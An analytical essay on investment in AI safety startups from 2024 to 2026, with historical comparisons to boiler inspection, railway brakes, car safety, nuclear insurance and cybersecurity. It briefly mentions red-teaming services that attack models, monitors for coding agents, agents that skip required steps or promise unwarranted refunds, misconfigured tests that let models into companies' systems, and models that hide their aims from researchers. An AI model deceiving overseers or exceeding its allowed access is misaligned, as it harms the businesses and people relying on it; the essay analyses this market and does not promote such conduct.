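Companies that sell AI safety in some form announced raising about $1.5 billion between January 2024 and April 2026. More than half of that went to products that secure, monitor or govern how organisations use AI. About a seventh went to Goodfire, the only company in the count whose main business is studying how models work internally. Startups are much more willing to disclose how much they raise than how they spend it.

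### Where the money went

Most of these figures come from *What are the fundraising trends in the AI safety market?* (2026), a list by New Market Pitch, a firm that sells market reports. It covers companies that devote more than 80% of their activity to reducing harms and failures from AI systems. It leaves out the developers of the most advanced models, grants, acquisitions, and investments below $300,000 or of undisclosed size.

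By this definition, investors put in $369 million in 2024, $626 million in 2025 and $439 million in the first months of 2026. A few big investments account for most of the growth. The median investment fell from about $18 million in 2024 to $9 million in 2025, even though the total rose by 70%. In 2026, the three largest investments made up more than four-fifths of the total.

The list has gaps. StartupIntros, a directory of investors, records a $50 million investment in Goodfire in April 2025 that New Market Pitch missed. With that added, and with each company sorted by its main product, the money divides like this:

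| What the companies mainly do | Raised | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Secure, monitor or govern organisations' use of AI | $824 million | 56% |
| Rank models by which answers people prefer (LMArena) | $250 million | 17% |
| Study and change models' internals (Goodfire) | $200 million | 13% |
| Test business applications and agents | $129 million | 9% |
| Test the most advanced models for hacking ability (Irregular) | $80 million | 5% |

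The grouping is rough, because many security companies also attack models to find their weak points, and a monitor that a bank buys to stop data leaks might one day catch a misaligned agent. But very little of the first group's money was meant for that purpose.

LMArena raised more than any other company on the list, but it's hard to see why it belongs there. It runs Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues found that models' scores there rose with their general capability. A team that only wanted a better chatbot would value the rankings at least as much as a safety team would. Without LMArena, the total is about $1.2 billion.

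### The companies behind the figures

Goodfire announced its February 2026 investment, at a valuation of $1.25 billion, in *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. The company offers to help customers design models and to extract scientific knowledge from them, and its partners include Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic. Some investors may therefore be betting on medical discoveries rather than alignment, and nobody outside the company can say how much of the money will fund each.

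When Apollo Research became a public benefit corporation, the venture firm 50Y led an investment in it. Apollo said the investment would build up its product work but did not disclose the amount.

Investors valued Irregular at $450 million, according to a source close to the deal quoted in *Irregular raises $80 million to secure frontier AI models* (Brandom, 2025). The company reported annual revenue in the millions (Irregular, 2025). Even if revenue was $9 million, the valuation is fifty times annual sales. That is far more than investors usually pay for a consultancy, so they must expect revenue from Irregular's testing to grow faster than its staff.

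Gray Swan has more than 20 customers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and runs Arena, a public competition in which people try to make AI models misbehave (Gray Swan, 2026). According to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, about 15,000 security specialists use Arena. One of them, an engineer at a games company, took on more than 1,000 challenges in almost a year and won $10,000, or less than $10 a challenge. Gray Swan uses the attacks participants find to train Shade, an AI agent that continuously attacks customers' systems, and to improve Cygnal, which blocks harmful requests and answers. This lets the company sell the same expertise many times over. Forbes BiH gives its valuation as $200 million.

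Alice, an Israeli company formerly called ActiveFence, spent years cataloguing harmful material on the internet before it began testing AI models. Dina (2026), in *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*, reports that its chief executive told Bloomberg the company was worth close to $1 billion, while Israeli newspapers reported $700 million to $800 million. Alice (2026) says that its annual recurring revenue is approaching $100 million and that its AI business has grown by more than 500% in two years. The company doesn't say how large the AI business is, and growth of 500% could mean going from $2 million to $12 million or from $10 million to $60 million. Investors may have paid mainly for the older business of protecting social networks.

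The smaller investments mostly fund companies that work on everyday failures. Lakera, based in Zurich, protects chatbots from hackers who try to trick them into revealing company data (Fortune, 2024). Plurai, which raised $13 million, tests AI agents in a copy of a customer's software and documents to catch mistakes before the agents are put to real use (Jolyen, 2026). It also plans to use the results to train small models for specific jobs, which would make it partly a capabilities company. Pretxt supervises agents that skip required steps or promise customers refunds they shouldn't get. Sequent makes software that proves that code follows its rules. Dina reports that the company grew out of a flaw its chief executive had accidentally introduced into a programming language. Attackers used the flaw to steal more than $60 million in 2023.

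The table shows how these investments fare against the five questions that define an alignment product.

| Date | Company | Product | Amount | Lead investors | Alignment product? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Lakera | Protection for business chatbots | $20 million | Atomico | No, security | Fortune |
| April 2025 | Goodfire | Interpretability tools | $50 million | Not listed | Yes, if customers use the tools to check models as well as improve them | StartupIntros |
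| September 2025 | Irregular | Hacking tests for advanced models | $80 million | Sequoia, Redpoint | Depends on what developers do with the results | Irregular |
| January 2026 | Apollo Research | Monitoring of coding agents | Undisclosed | 50Y | Probably | Apollo Research |
| February 2026 | Goodfire | Interpretability tools | $150 million | B Capital | As in April 2025 | Goodfire |
| May 2026 | Gray Swan | Automated attacks and filters | $40 million | Wing, Madrona | Partly; most of the attacks imitate human misuse | Gray Swan |
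| August 2026 | Alice | Attacks on models, and filters for businesses | $140 million | Apax Digital | Partly, for the tests before release | Alice |
| November 2026 | Plurai | Simulated tests of business agents | $13 million | Team8 | No, reliability | Jolyen |
| November 2026 | Sequent | Proofs about software | $2.2 million | Frachtis, Metaplanet | Not yet; it secures software around a model | Dina |
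| Late 2026 | Pretxt | Supervision of business agents | $5 million | Not stated | No, reliability | Pretxt |

### Investors who specialise in safety

General venture firms led most of the large investments in the table. Specialist safety investors tend to invest earlier and in much smaller amounts, and they define safety broadly.

Juniper Ventures backs AI assurance companies. *Juniper Ventures*, written for MATS, a training programme in AI safety research, lists energy, computer hardware, audits, interpretability and identity checks for AI agents among the areas the firm wants to fund. The firm's portfolio includes Goodfire and AIUC, which insures AI agents. According to DNV, the first three investments from Juniper's second fund were Apollo, Alien Labs, which verifies the identities of people and AI agents, and Workshop Labs, which builds private AI systems for people with sensitive data.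 Of the three, only Apollo works mainly on misaligned models.

DNV put $2.5 million into that fund after working with Juniper for six months, as part of its own plan to invest in AI assurance. DNV certifies industrial equipment and will need ways to certify the AI inside it, so it could gain from the startups' tools even if the fund's returns are poor. That may make it more patient than a pension fund, though it will prefer tools that suit factories and ships.

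Geoff Ralston wrote of his Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund in *Accelerating Safely* that "if it is related to AI safety and / or security, we're interested." He meets with founders weekly and, according to McKay, helps them apply to Y Combinator. His portfolio has more than 25 companies, according to Granted AI's directory of funding sources, *1,000+ Opportunities*.

The fund invests $100,000 in each company in exchange for a right to shares when the company next raises money, at a price that values the company at no more than $10 million. This gives the fund a stake of at least 1%. If three later rounds each dilute the stake by a fifth, about half a percent remains. Twenty-five such investments cost $2.5 million, and to triple that sum, the fund would need the companies to sell for about $1.5 billion in total. So even a very small fund specializing in safety depends on one or two big successes.

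Metaplanet, which helped lead the investment in Sequent, is the investment firm of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Dina notes that Tallinn also led an early investment in Anthropic. He was one of the donors behind the AI Safety Fund as well. An investor who also gives grants can choose whichever type of funding suits a project, and can presumably accept a lower return than a fund that must repay limited partners.

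### Who buys the startups

Investors in business security have already had some exits. In 2025, larger security companies announced deals to buy at least four of the startups on New Market Pitch's list. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security, Cato Networks bought Aim Security, and Check Point bought Lakera. The four startups had raised $131 million in 2024, more than a third of the list's total for that year. Gartner (2026), a technology research and advisory firm, expects more such purchases as security companies fill gaps in their product lines.

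Early acquisitions help explain why investors like AI security startups. A fund that backed Lakera in 2024 had a buyer for its shares about a year later, well within the fund's ten-year life. Check Point said Lakera would be the foundation of a new centre for AI security, so the purchase did not simply end the team's research. But researchers at the centre have to justify their budget by protecting Check Point's customers, who worry much more about stolen data than about scheming. A better jailbreak detector would probably be easier to get approved than a study of whether models hide their aims.

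Interpretability startups may now attract acquirers as well as investors. OpenAI explored buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to work out why its AI had caused security breaches.

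If the investors in Goodfire's February round got 12% of the company for their $150 million, their stake would be worth $600 million at a $5 billion purchase price, four times what they paid a few months earlier. This is the best evidence so far that a company doing alignment research could satisfy a venture fund. But it comes from only one possible buyer in the middle of a crisis, and exploring a purchase doesn't commit that buyer to pay.

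If OpenAI bought Goodfire, the public could end up with less safety research than before. OpenAI would be better able to investigate its own models, but it could stop selling the company's tools to other developers and stop publishing the Goodfire researchers' findings. Anthropic, which owns part of Goodfire, might lose a supplier to its main competitor. Goodfire could also no longer act as an independent check on OpenAI's models.

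### How big the market might become

Gartner forecasts that organisations will spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026, $4.8 billion in 2027 and almost $7.7 billion in 2028. It names four kinds of product, and expects them to sell as follows:

| Product | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Security for AI applications | $508 million | $851 million |
| Control over how employees use AI | $433 million | $749 million |
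| Governance software | $275 million | $462 million |
| Gateways, which AI requests must pass through | $251 million | $429 million |
| Other | $1,368 million | $2,292 million |

None of the products Gartner names is designed to detect hidden aims in a model. Some of the "other" spending, which is nearly half of the total, might go to such products, but Gartner does not break that category down. The forecast is therefore encouraging for startups that begin by selling security, but it provides very little evidence of demand for interpretability products.

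Marius Hobbhahn's guess of 5 to 10% of spending implies a far bigger market than Gartner's figure, but he was imagining an economy in which AI does much of the work, while Gartner was forecasting software sales over the next two years. Eric Ho's similar percentage was a share of AI budgets and included compliance. All three estimates could be right because they describe different markets, which also lets founders quote the largest one to investors. Each source has a commercial interest, since Hobbhahn and Ho run safety companies and Gartner's clients include technology vendors.

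### Compared with other AI funding

On the broad definition, and including Goodfire's first large round, safety companies raised about $676 million in 2025, or about 0.36% of the estimated $190 billion of venture capital that went into AI that year. Goodfire and Irregular, which work most directly on the behaviour of advanced models, together received about 0.07% of the $190 billion.

Those sums are still large compared with philanthropic funding. Gray Swan alone raised about four times the $10 million that the AI Safety Fund started with. Goodfire's $150 million is almost four times what Open Philanthropy planned to spend over five months through its call for safety research.

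But a dollar of investment buys less research than a dollar of grants. Gray Swan says that its $40 million will speed up sales and marketing, deepen its work with AI developers and expand its team. A company may also make one investment last two or three years. If Goodfire spent its $150 million over three years and half of it went on research, that would be $25 million a year, still a very large budget for interpretability outside the big developers. (The half is a guess.)

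Grants and investment can also fund successive stages of the same work. The Frontier Model Forum gave Apollo a grant for monitors, and Apollo's investors are now paying to turn monitoring into a product. Counting only the investment would credit the market with work that donors helped start.

### What happened to clean energy

Investors have been enthusiastic about companies with a public purpose before. Between 2006 and 2011, they put more than $25 billion into clean energy startups and got back less than half, according to *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and colleagues, 2016). Funding for new companies then dried up, although the world needed new energy technology as much as ever.

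The startups that depended most on new science, those developing new materials, chemical processes or hardware, took the most money and gave the lowest returns. Software companies did better. Gaddy and colleagues give several reasons for the difference. The science-based companies took longer to develop a product than a venture fund could comfortably wait. They then needed factories, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone knew whether the product would sell. Their products, such as electricity or fuel, had to compete on price with what customers already bought. The big energy companies that might have acquired them rarely wanted to pay extra for future growth.

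Alignment startups don't need factories, so a failed idea costs only salaries and computing time. Investors can find out that it doesn't work after spending a few million dollars instead of a few hundred million. If Goodfire finds a better way to read a model's internals, it can give the method to every customer within days. The big AI companies also seem more willing to pay for promising research than the energy companies were, judging by OpenAI's interest in Goodfire.

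The comparison looks worse on time and customers. An interpretability company, like a battery company, can spend years on a method without knowing whether it will work, and the customer it most needs to convince may be one of only five. Its product may also have to compete with ordinary training, which is cheaper. A developer that can stop most visible misbehaviour that way has little commercial reason to pay for an explanation of what the model is doing inside. Security software avoids most of these problems, as energy software did, which is one more reason to expect venture investors to keep funding it.

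Clean energy also shows how a run of bad investments can hurt later companies. If Goodfire were to fail because its customers didn't need interpretability yet, investors might turn down a better interpretability company five years later, even if customers needed it by then. A donor who cares about the problem is less likely to reject the later company because of Goodfire's failure.

### How much safety the money has bought

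Large investments show that investors expect profits. To show that it has made AI safer, a company needs measured results, or at least some sign that developers act on its findings.

Goodfire reports that it halved a language model's hallucinations in an experiment that used interpretability in training, but customers already notice and dislike hallucinations.

Goodfire's Alzheimer's research may be relevant to alignment. Its researchers studied the internals of a model built by the company Prima Mente and identified what they describe as a new class of biological markers for the disease. If other scientists confirm the result, it will show that interpretability can find something true inside a model that nobody knew to look for. Finding a hidden aim would require the same ability, but a deceptive model, unlike Prima Mente's, would have a reason to conceal what researchers were trying to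 find.

The best evidence for Gray Swan is that developers use its work. The company says it is cited in 11 recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's risks and how they tested for them. Those citations are harder to fake than a customer list, although one of Gray Swan's founders, Zico Kolter, also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes BiH. The citations show that developers ran the tests, but not whether they fixed the problems the tests found. Gray Swan could show whether they did by publishing how often its attacks succeeded before and after each developer's fixes.

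Alice says it works with eight of the ten leading AI developers and employs more than 150 researchers. Those numbers describe its size but don't show whether its tests have ever led to changes in a model.

Irregular has done both good and harm. Its *Introducing Frontier AI Security* points to a paper the company wrote with the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights from theft. Any developer can use the paper for free. But about eight months after announcing its $80 million in funding, the company was running the misconfigured tests that let models into real companies' systems.

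## Safety as a business in earlier dangerous technologies

Older industries offer better evidence than AI on whether selling safety saves lives, because deaths in those industries were counted. Companies have made money from inspecting boilers, making train brakes, protecting people in car crashes and securing computers, and nuclear power companies set up their own insurer and inspection body. These cases can be compared by who paid for safety, how buyers knew it worked, what made the rest of the industry adopt it, and what happened to deaths or losses. Usually some buyers paid voluntarily, but the others tended to wait until the law required it.

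### Boiler inspection in Britain

A steam boiler bursts when the pressure inside exceeds what its iron plates can withstand. Recorded explosions killed 209 people in Britain in the 1840s and 710 in the 1860s, according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. Some workers put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure. A factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old boy in sole charge of boilers below four storeys of people.

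In 1855, 271 steam users around Manchester started an association whose inspectors visited members' boilers for 30 shillings (£1.50) per boiler a year. Its founder, the engineer William Fairbairn, hoped it would also remove "any pretence for Government inspection". The inspectors only gave advice, and the association lost nothing if a boiler they had approved blew up. It refused to sell insurance because it thought being insured would make owners careless, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when insurers do more to prevent accidents than the insurance does to encourage them.

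Customers preferred inspectors who had money at stake. Rival companies began offering inspection together with insurance in 1859. By 1864 they had taken so much business that the Manchester association agreed to pay if a boiler it had inspected exploded.

But insurers often had little money at stake. Some owners bought policies of about £100 just to get a cheap inspection. In the 1860s, about 48 boilers exploded each year out of perhaps 100,000 to 200,000, so the expected loss on such a policy was at most about a shilling a year. An insurer that cared only about claims would not spend 30 shillings on an inspection to save a shilling, and Bartrip reports that some insurers skipped inspections when they had little to lose.

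Voluntary inspection also missed the most dangerous boilers. In 1870 it covered fewer than 20,000, at most a fifth of the total, and a witness told Parliament that the owners who paid for it were mostly the careful ones. If an inspector found a bad boiler, the insurer could refuse to renew the policy but could not shut the boiler down. Some owners kept using boilers their insurers had rejected, occasionally with disastrous results. Others would not stop production long enough for a proper examination.

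The boiler inspection companies opposed compulsory inspection. In 1869, board members of one company went to London to lobby against a bill to require it, and the bill died without a debate. A parliamentary committee then studied the question, and its chairman also sat on the committee of the Manchester association. The law Parliament passed in 1882 provided only for inquiries after explosions.

Deaths from boiler explosions fell anyway, from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 33 a year in 1881–85, while the use of steam power grew. Private inspection, stronger steel, better riveting and an 1880 law that made it easier for injured workers to claim damages may all have helped. Before that law, a boiler-maker told Parliament that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". Bartrip does not claim to know how much each change contributed.

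### The Hartford company and the engineering code

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company introduced combined boiler inspection and insurance to America in 1866. Its early rates were 1 to 1.5% of the amount insured, so the owner of a two-boiler plant with $4,000 of cover might pay $40 a year. According to Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written for other insurers around 1916, boiler insurers spent about half their premiums on inspection. Owners got longer-lasting boilers as well as protection from explosions.

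Buyers could easily see what they were paying for. In 1915, inspectors found 178,992 defects and judged 22,077 of them dangerous, such as cracked plates and overloaded safety valves. An owner who doubted the report could look at the crack himself. Fitch found that insurers paid out less in claims when they inspected properly, and warned that cutting back on inspection would cost them more than it saved.

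Hartford succeeded as a safety business and still exists, now called HSB, but it did not make American boilers safe. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported, from Hartford's records, that 170 boilers exploded in 1880 and killed 259 people. By 1897 Hartford was counting about one explosion a day, though the number of boilers had also grown. Hartford could not inspect boilers whose owners never hired it.

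Wider change followed an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, in March 1905, which killed 58 people. Massachusetts adopted rules on maximum boiler pressure and boiler construction. In 1914 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published the first edition of a national boiler code, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. To get the code enforced, a group of chief inspectors formed the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors in 1919, seeking "one code, one inspector, and one stamp" across the states.

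Around the end of the twentieth century, boilers and other pressure vessels killed 127 people in North America in ten years, or just under 13 a year, according to ACHR News' *Boiler Accident Reports*. Much of the improvement since 1880 must have come from better engineering and from factories replacing steam with electricity. But the boiler code at least applied to careless owners, whom Hartford could only refuse to insure.

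Locomotives show that rules could work without much insurance. Railways mostly left locomotive boilers uninsured, and explosions sometimes destroyed whole engines. Fitch noticed fewer explosions a few years after the federal railway regulator took control of the design and inspection of these boilers, though he had only a year or two of figures.

### Two laws for steamboats

American steamboats provide a better test of compulsory inspection, because Congress tried it twice and historians have estimated how far people travelled on them. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) combines these estimates with records of explosions on the western rivers from 1825 to 1860.

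The first law, in 1838, had no measurable effect. Boat owners paid inspectors $5 per inspection, and the law gave inspectors no standard to apply, so many inspections were careless or fraudulent. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing, which Shavell later described as the judgment-proof problem.

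The second law, in 1852, created a federal inspection service that the owners did not pay for. Inspectors tested each boiler by filling it with water at one and a half times its working pressure. They could also order repairs, and they licensed the engineers. Langlois and colleagues compared explosions per mile before and after the law, allowing for the existing trend, the age of the boats and how crowded they were. Their estimate implies that the law reduced explosions by about 65%. They had only eight years of data after 1852, so something else could explain part of the drop. But the result is believable, because paying auditors independently also led them to report pollution more honestly in the Gujarat experiment.

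Steamboats had been getting safer long before that. In 1825 there was one explosion for every 13 million miles that passengers and crew travelled, and in 1851 one for every 179 million. Craftsmen had made many small improvements, including a pump that kept water flowing into the boiler while a boat stood at the dock. Owners had reason to buy such equipment because an explosion destroyed the boat.

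But nobody in the business paid for the basic research. Between 1831 and 1836 the federal government funded experiments at the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia, where a team blew up boilers in a quarry and disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler turned into explosive gas. The institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and boat operators went on arguing about the causes until a government office published 10,000 copies of long extracts in 1849. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have saved more lives than the regulations did. Arrow expected companies to underfund this kind of research.

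### Westinghouse's brake and the 1893 law

George Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869. In the automatic version, a loss of air pressure applied the brakes, so a train that broke in two would stop by itself. Railway managers at first doubted that air could stop a train, but by 1880 they had fitted the brake to 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars, according to Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad*.

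Most of the danger to workers was on freight trains, where brakemen ran along the roofs of moving cars to turn the brakes by hand. Other men stood between cars to join them with a metal link and pin. People judged a brakeman's experience by how many fingers he had lost. *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (McDonald, 1993) reports that in 1893 one in nine trainmen was injured and one in 115 died.

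A brake is easy to judge because anyone can measure a train's stopping distance. When the Burlington railway hosted trials on long freight trains in 1886 and 1887, the results revealed shortcomings in Westinghouse's brake, and he redesigned it. The trials also led the car builders' association to promote the automatic car coupler that Eli Janney had patented in 1873. Aldrich notes in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970* that the new brakes and couplers also made railways more productive, and that companies began installing them on freight cars after 1888, before any federal law required it. This equipment is probably the best historical example of a negative alignment tax, since it was safer and also did the job better.

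Only about a quarter of railway equipment had automatic couplers by 1893. One reason is that an automatic coupler works properly only if the next car has a compatible one, and cars constantly travelled on other companies' lines. If a quarter of cars had the new coupler and railways joined cars at random, only one connection in sixteen would be between two cars that had it. Each railway therefore had a reason to wait for the others to adopt it first.

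The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required power brakes and automatic couplers on interstate trains starting in 1898. Companies that broke the law faced a $100 fine for each violation. They could no longer defeat an injured worker's claim by arguing that he had known about the illegal equipment and accepted the risk. The regulator granted extensions, so the law took full effect only in August 1900.

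Aldrich's figures show how many trainmen died per thousand each year:

| | 1889 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|
| United States: coupling cars | 1.73 | 0.78 |
| United States: falling from cars or hitting overhead obstructions | 3.25 | 2.03 |
| United States: other causes | 3.54 | 4.54 |
| United States: all causes | 8.52 | 7.35 |
| Britain: coupling cars | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Britain: all causes | 4.26 | 2.21 |

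Deaths from the two dangers the equipment addressed fell by 44%, but deaths from other causes rose, so the total fell by only 14%. British trainmen's overall death rate nearly halved over the same period, although their coupling deaths fell much less. The brakes and couplers clearly worked, but a company selling them could truthfully report a huge success while the job remained extremely dangerous.

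The law also accounts for only part of the drop in coupling deaths. In McDonald's figures, deaths fell from 310 in 1893 to 181 in 1894, years before the law's deadline. Railways were already buying the equipment, and a depression had reduced traffic. Over the longer period to 1908, the injury rate from coupling fell by 77% and the death rate by 59%.

Making accidents more expensive for employers helped reduce dangers that no single device could remove. A trainman's death cost a railway perhaps $200 before Congress strengthened workers' claims in 1908, and about $2,000 afterwards. A $100,000 programme that prevented 100 deaths would have saved the railway $20,000 before the change and $200,000 after it, so a manager who cared only about money would now have approved it. Most states then made employers compensate injured workers without a lawsuit. Aldrich credits these changes with starting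 the long decline in workplace accidents. In steel, fatal accidents per hour worked fell by about two-thirds between 1910–13 and the late 1930s.

Small companies improved less. Their insurers charged them much the same premium whatever their accident record, so they saved almost nothing by being careful.

### Whether safety sells cars

In 1956 Ford advertised its cars' stronger door latches and safer steering wheel, and offered seat belts and padded dashboards as extras. Chevrolet sold more cars that year, and many people in the industry concluded that safety doesn't sell. The sales figures were weak evidence for this, because Chevrolet had also outsold Ford in 1955, before the campaign, and sales fell across the American industry in 1956. A fair test would have compared similar cars at similar prices, some with the safety advertising and some without. True or not, the belief gave other manufacturers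 a reason not to try selling safety.

Volvo had more success with safety as a selling point. Its engineer Nils Bohlin designed the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent for free. Volvo says the belt has saved more than a million lives. That is plausible, because the American road safety agency estimates that seat belts of all kinds saved about 330,000 lives in the United States between 1960 and 2012.

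Volvo's decision to open its seat belt patent was not responsible for all the lives that belts have saved. The American patent dated from 1962 and would have expired in 1979. In the early 1980s, only about one in seven Americans wore a belt, and use rose after states began to require it in 1984. Most of the American lives saved by belts must therefore have been saved after the patent would have expired. Opening the patent removed one obstacle to fitting belts in cars, but it took laws and policing to get people to wear them.

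In 1966 Congress gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. According to National Safety Council figures, which Langlois and colleagues use for comparison with steamboats, deaths per mile driven had already fallen by two-thirds between the mid-1920s and 1957. The rate fell by only 8% in the ten years to 1967, then by 39% in the next ten. So cars and roads had improved greatly without federal standards, but that progress had nearly stopped by the time Congress acted. Lower speed limits from 1974 also contributed to the later fall.

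Standards set a minimum, while crash ratings give manufacturers a reason to exceed it. American insurers fund an institute that has published ratings from its own crash tests since 1995. It reports that drivers of cars with its top rating in one frontal test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the lowest rating. A buyer could not learn this from a test drive or even years of ordinary driving. Crashes are common enough for the institute to check its ratings against them, and insurers pay for the work because safer cars reduce their claims. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, adds that insurers charge more to cover vehicles that are statistically likelier to have accidents, so owners' premiums also reflect some of the risk.

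### How nuclear operators insured and inspected each other

Accidents at nuclear plants are too rare for this kind of checking, and the worst could cost more than any insurer would cover. In the 1950s, American power companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 therefore capped liability at $560 million per accident. Private insurers provided $60 million of this, and the government promised the rest. The cap let the industry start but left victims or taxpayers to bear any larger loss.

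Congress later replaced the government's share with money from the operators. If an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, every operator must contribute up to roughly $160 million for each of its reactors. Altogether, about $16 billion is now available. An operator can therefore lose a lot of money because of a mistake at another operator's plant, which gives it a reason to care how its competitors behave.

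The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 gave nuclear plant operators a stronger incentive to invest in safety. Insurers paid about $71 million for claims and legal costs, while the clean-up cost about $1 billion and the reactor never ran again. Operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later that year. The institute visits and grades each plant, then tells chief executives the results in front of one another. Operators also own a mutual insurer that covers damage to their plants and bases its premiums partly on the institute's grades. An executive whose plant does badly faces embarrassment, higher costs and pressure from other executives, who know that another accident could end the industry.

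American reactors have since become much more reliable. They produced less than 60% of their possible output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, partly because they had fewer unplanned shutdowns. Frequent shutdowns lose money, so operators had a commercial reason to cooperate. The federal regulator, which could close a plant, also tightened its rules during those years, so the industry's own inspectors deserve only part of the credit.

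The absence of another meltdown also doesn't prove much. About 100 reactors running for 40 years make 4,000 reactor-years. If the true risk were one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none in that time. The institute therefore has to judge plants by smaller signs of trouble, such as faulty valves and operators who ignore procedures. It can do this because engineers understand fairly well how small faults in a reactor combine to cause a large accident.

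### Cybersecurity's growth and its continuing breaches

Cybersecurity resembles alignment startups more closely than any of these industries. Venture funds have put tens of billions of dollars into it, customers buy from it willingly, and Geoff Ralston cites it as a model. Yet losses from internet crime reported to the FBI rose from about $1.1 billion in 2015 to $16.6 billion in 2024. The increase doesn't show that security products fail, because people do more online than in 2015, they may report more crimes, and many of the losses come from fraud that no security software would stop. Without the products, losses might have been far higher. But nobody has reliable figures for cybersecurity like the steamboat counts of accidents and miles travelled, so nobody can say how much the industry has improved safety.

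In 2001 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that much bad security comes from bad incentives rather than bad technology. In one of his examples, cash machines, American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong. British banks could usually insist that their systems were secure and leave the customer with the loss, so they grew careless and suffered more fraud. In other cases the person who could prevent an attack is not its victim. Someone might pay for software that protects their own files but not for software that stops criminals from using their computer to attack a stranger. Gordon and Loeb's spending rule would not correct this, because a company that follows it counts only its own losses.

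Anderson also explained why software makers neglect security. The first company to win a large market often keeps it, because customers want what other customers already use. A company racing to win such a market will release its product early and fix the security later. Developers of AI models face a similar race. Software also has Akerlof's lemons problem, since buyers cannot tell a secure program from an insecure one.

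Attackers also have an advantage that has no equivalent in boiler safety, because they need only one fault that the defender has missed. In an example like one of Anderson's, a program contains a million faults, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests it for 1,000 hours will find about one. A defender who tests it for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but there is only a 1% chance that these include the one the attacker found.

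Insurance might have corrected some of these incentives, as it did for boilers, but for years it did little. A 2021 study by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research group, found that cyber insurance had improved security less than governments had hoped. Insurers had little data on which precautions worked, and they were competing for a growing market. Trout lists critics' general complaints about insurers, including that they encourage box-ticking and charge too little to win customers.

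Large losses then changed insurers' behaviour. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, multiplied around 2020, and insurers raised their prices sharply. Many refused to cover companies that did not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. This probably improved security practice, although insurers acted only after the attacks were common enough to hurt them. They could also see from their claims which customers had been easy to attack.

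### Air travel

Air travel, Ralston's other comparison for AI, has become extraordinarily safe. Researchers at MIT estimated that passengers worldwide faced one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22. Some of this improvement came from profitable innovation. Jet engines, for example, were faster and more reliable than piston engines. But regulators also had to make airlines buy equipment that was already for sale. A private company developed a device that warns pilots when they are about to fly into the ground, and American regulators required it on large airliners after a jet hit a mountain near Washington in 1974. Congress ordered airlines to install collision-warning systems after two aircraft collided over Los Angeles in 1986. Public investigators also publish the causes of crashes, so every airline can learn from one airline's disaster. Boeing's 737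 MAX shows what can happen when a safety feature depends on what customers choose to buy. A warning that two sensors disagreed worked only on aircraft with an optional display. The two aircraft that crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, did not have the display, though the warning might not have saved them. The claim that profitable innovation made flying safe is therefore about half right, because it leaves out the public bodies that found the causes of crashes and spread the remedies.

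### What AI lacks

Alignment companies would be in a much stronger position if AI disasters were as frequent as boiler explosions. Suppose an insurer covers 20,000 boilers, and one in 2,000 would explode each year without inspection. The insurer would expect 50 explosions in five years without inspection and about 25 if inspection halved the risk. That difference is too large to be chance, so it could safely cut its premiums. An insurer covering a disaster expected once a century would learn from its claims whether a precaution works as slowly as the buyer of a monitor for AI agents learns from experience whether the monitor works.

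In boiler insurance, Fitch treated explosions far worse than normal as a separate "catastrophe hazard." He wrote that this hazard, like earthquake risk, could not be gauged from past losses. He advised insurers to provide the best possible inspection service. This made sense because the cracked plates and faulty valves that caused ordinary explosions could also cause terrible ones, so inspectors learned about catastrophes from smaller accidents. By contrast, engineers who study an AI agent that deletes the wrong folder may learn little about one that deliberately deceives them.

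*Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance* (Katzman, 1987) says a risk is easy to insure when there are many similar risks that don't all produce losses at once, the insured does not gain from a loss, everyone can agree that a loss has happened, and losses are frequent enough for insurers to calculate a price. Boilers did well on all of these conditions, although Fitch records an 1894 explosion in Pennsylvania that involved 36 boilers at once. An AI catastrophe could fail most of them. Thousands of companies may use the same model, so one fault could affect them all at once, and a model with hidden aims might do damage that nobody traces back to it.

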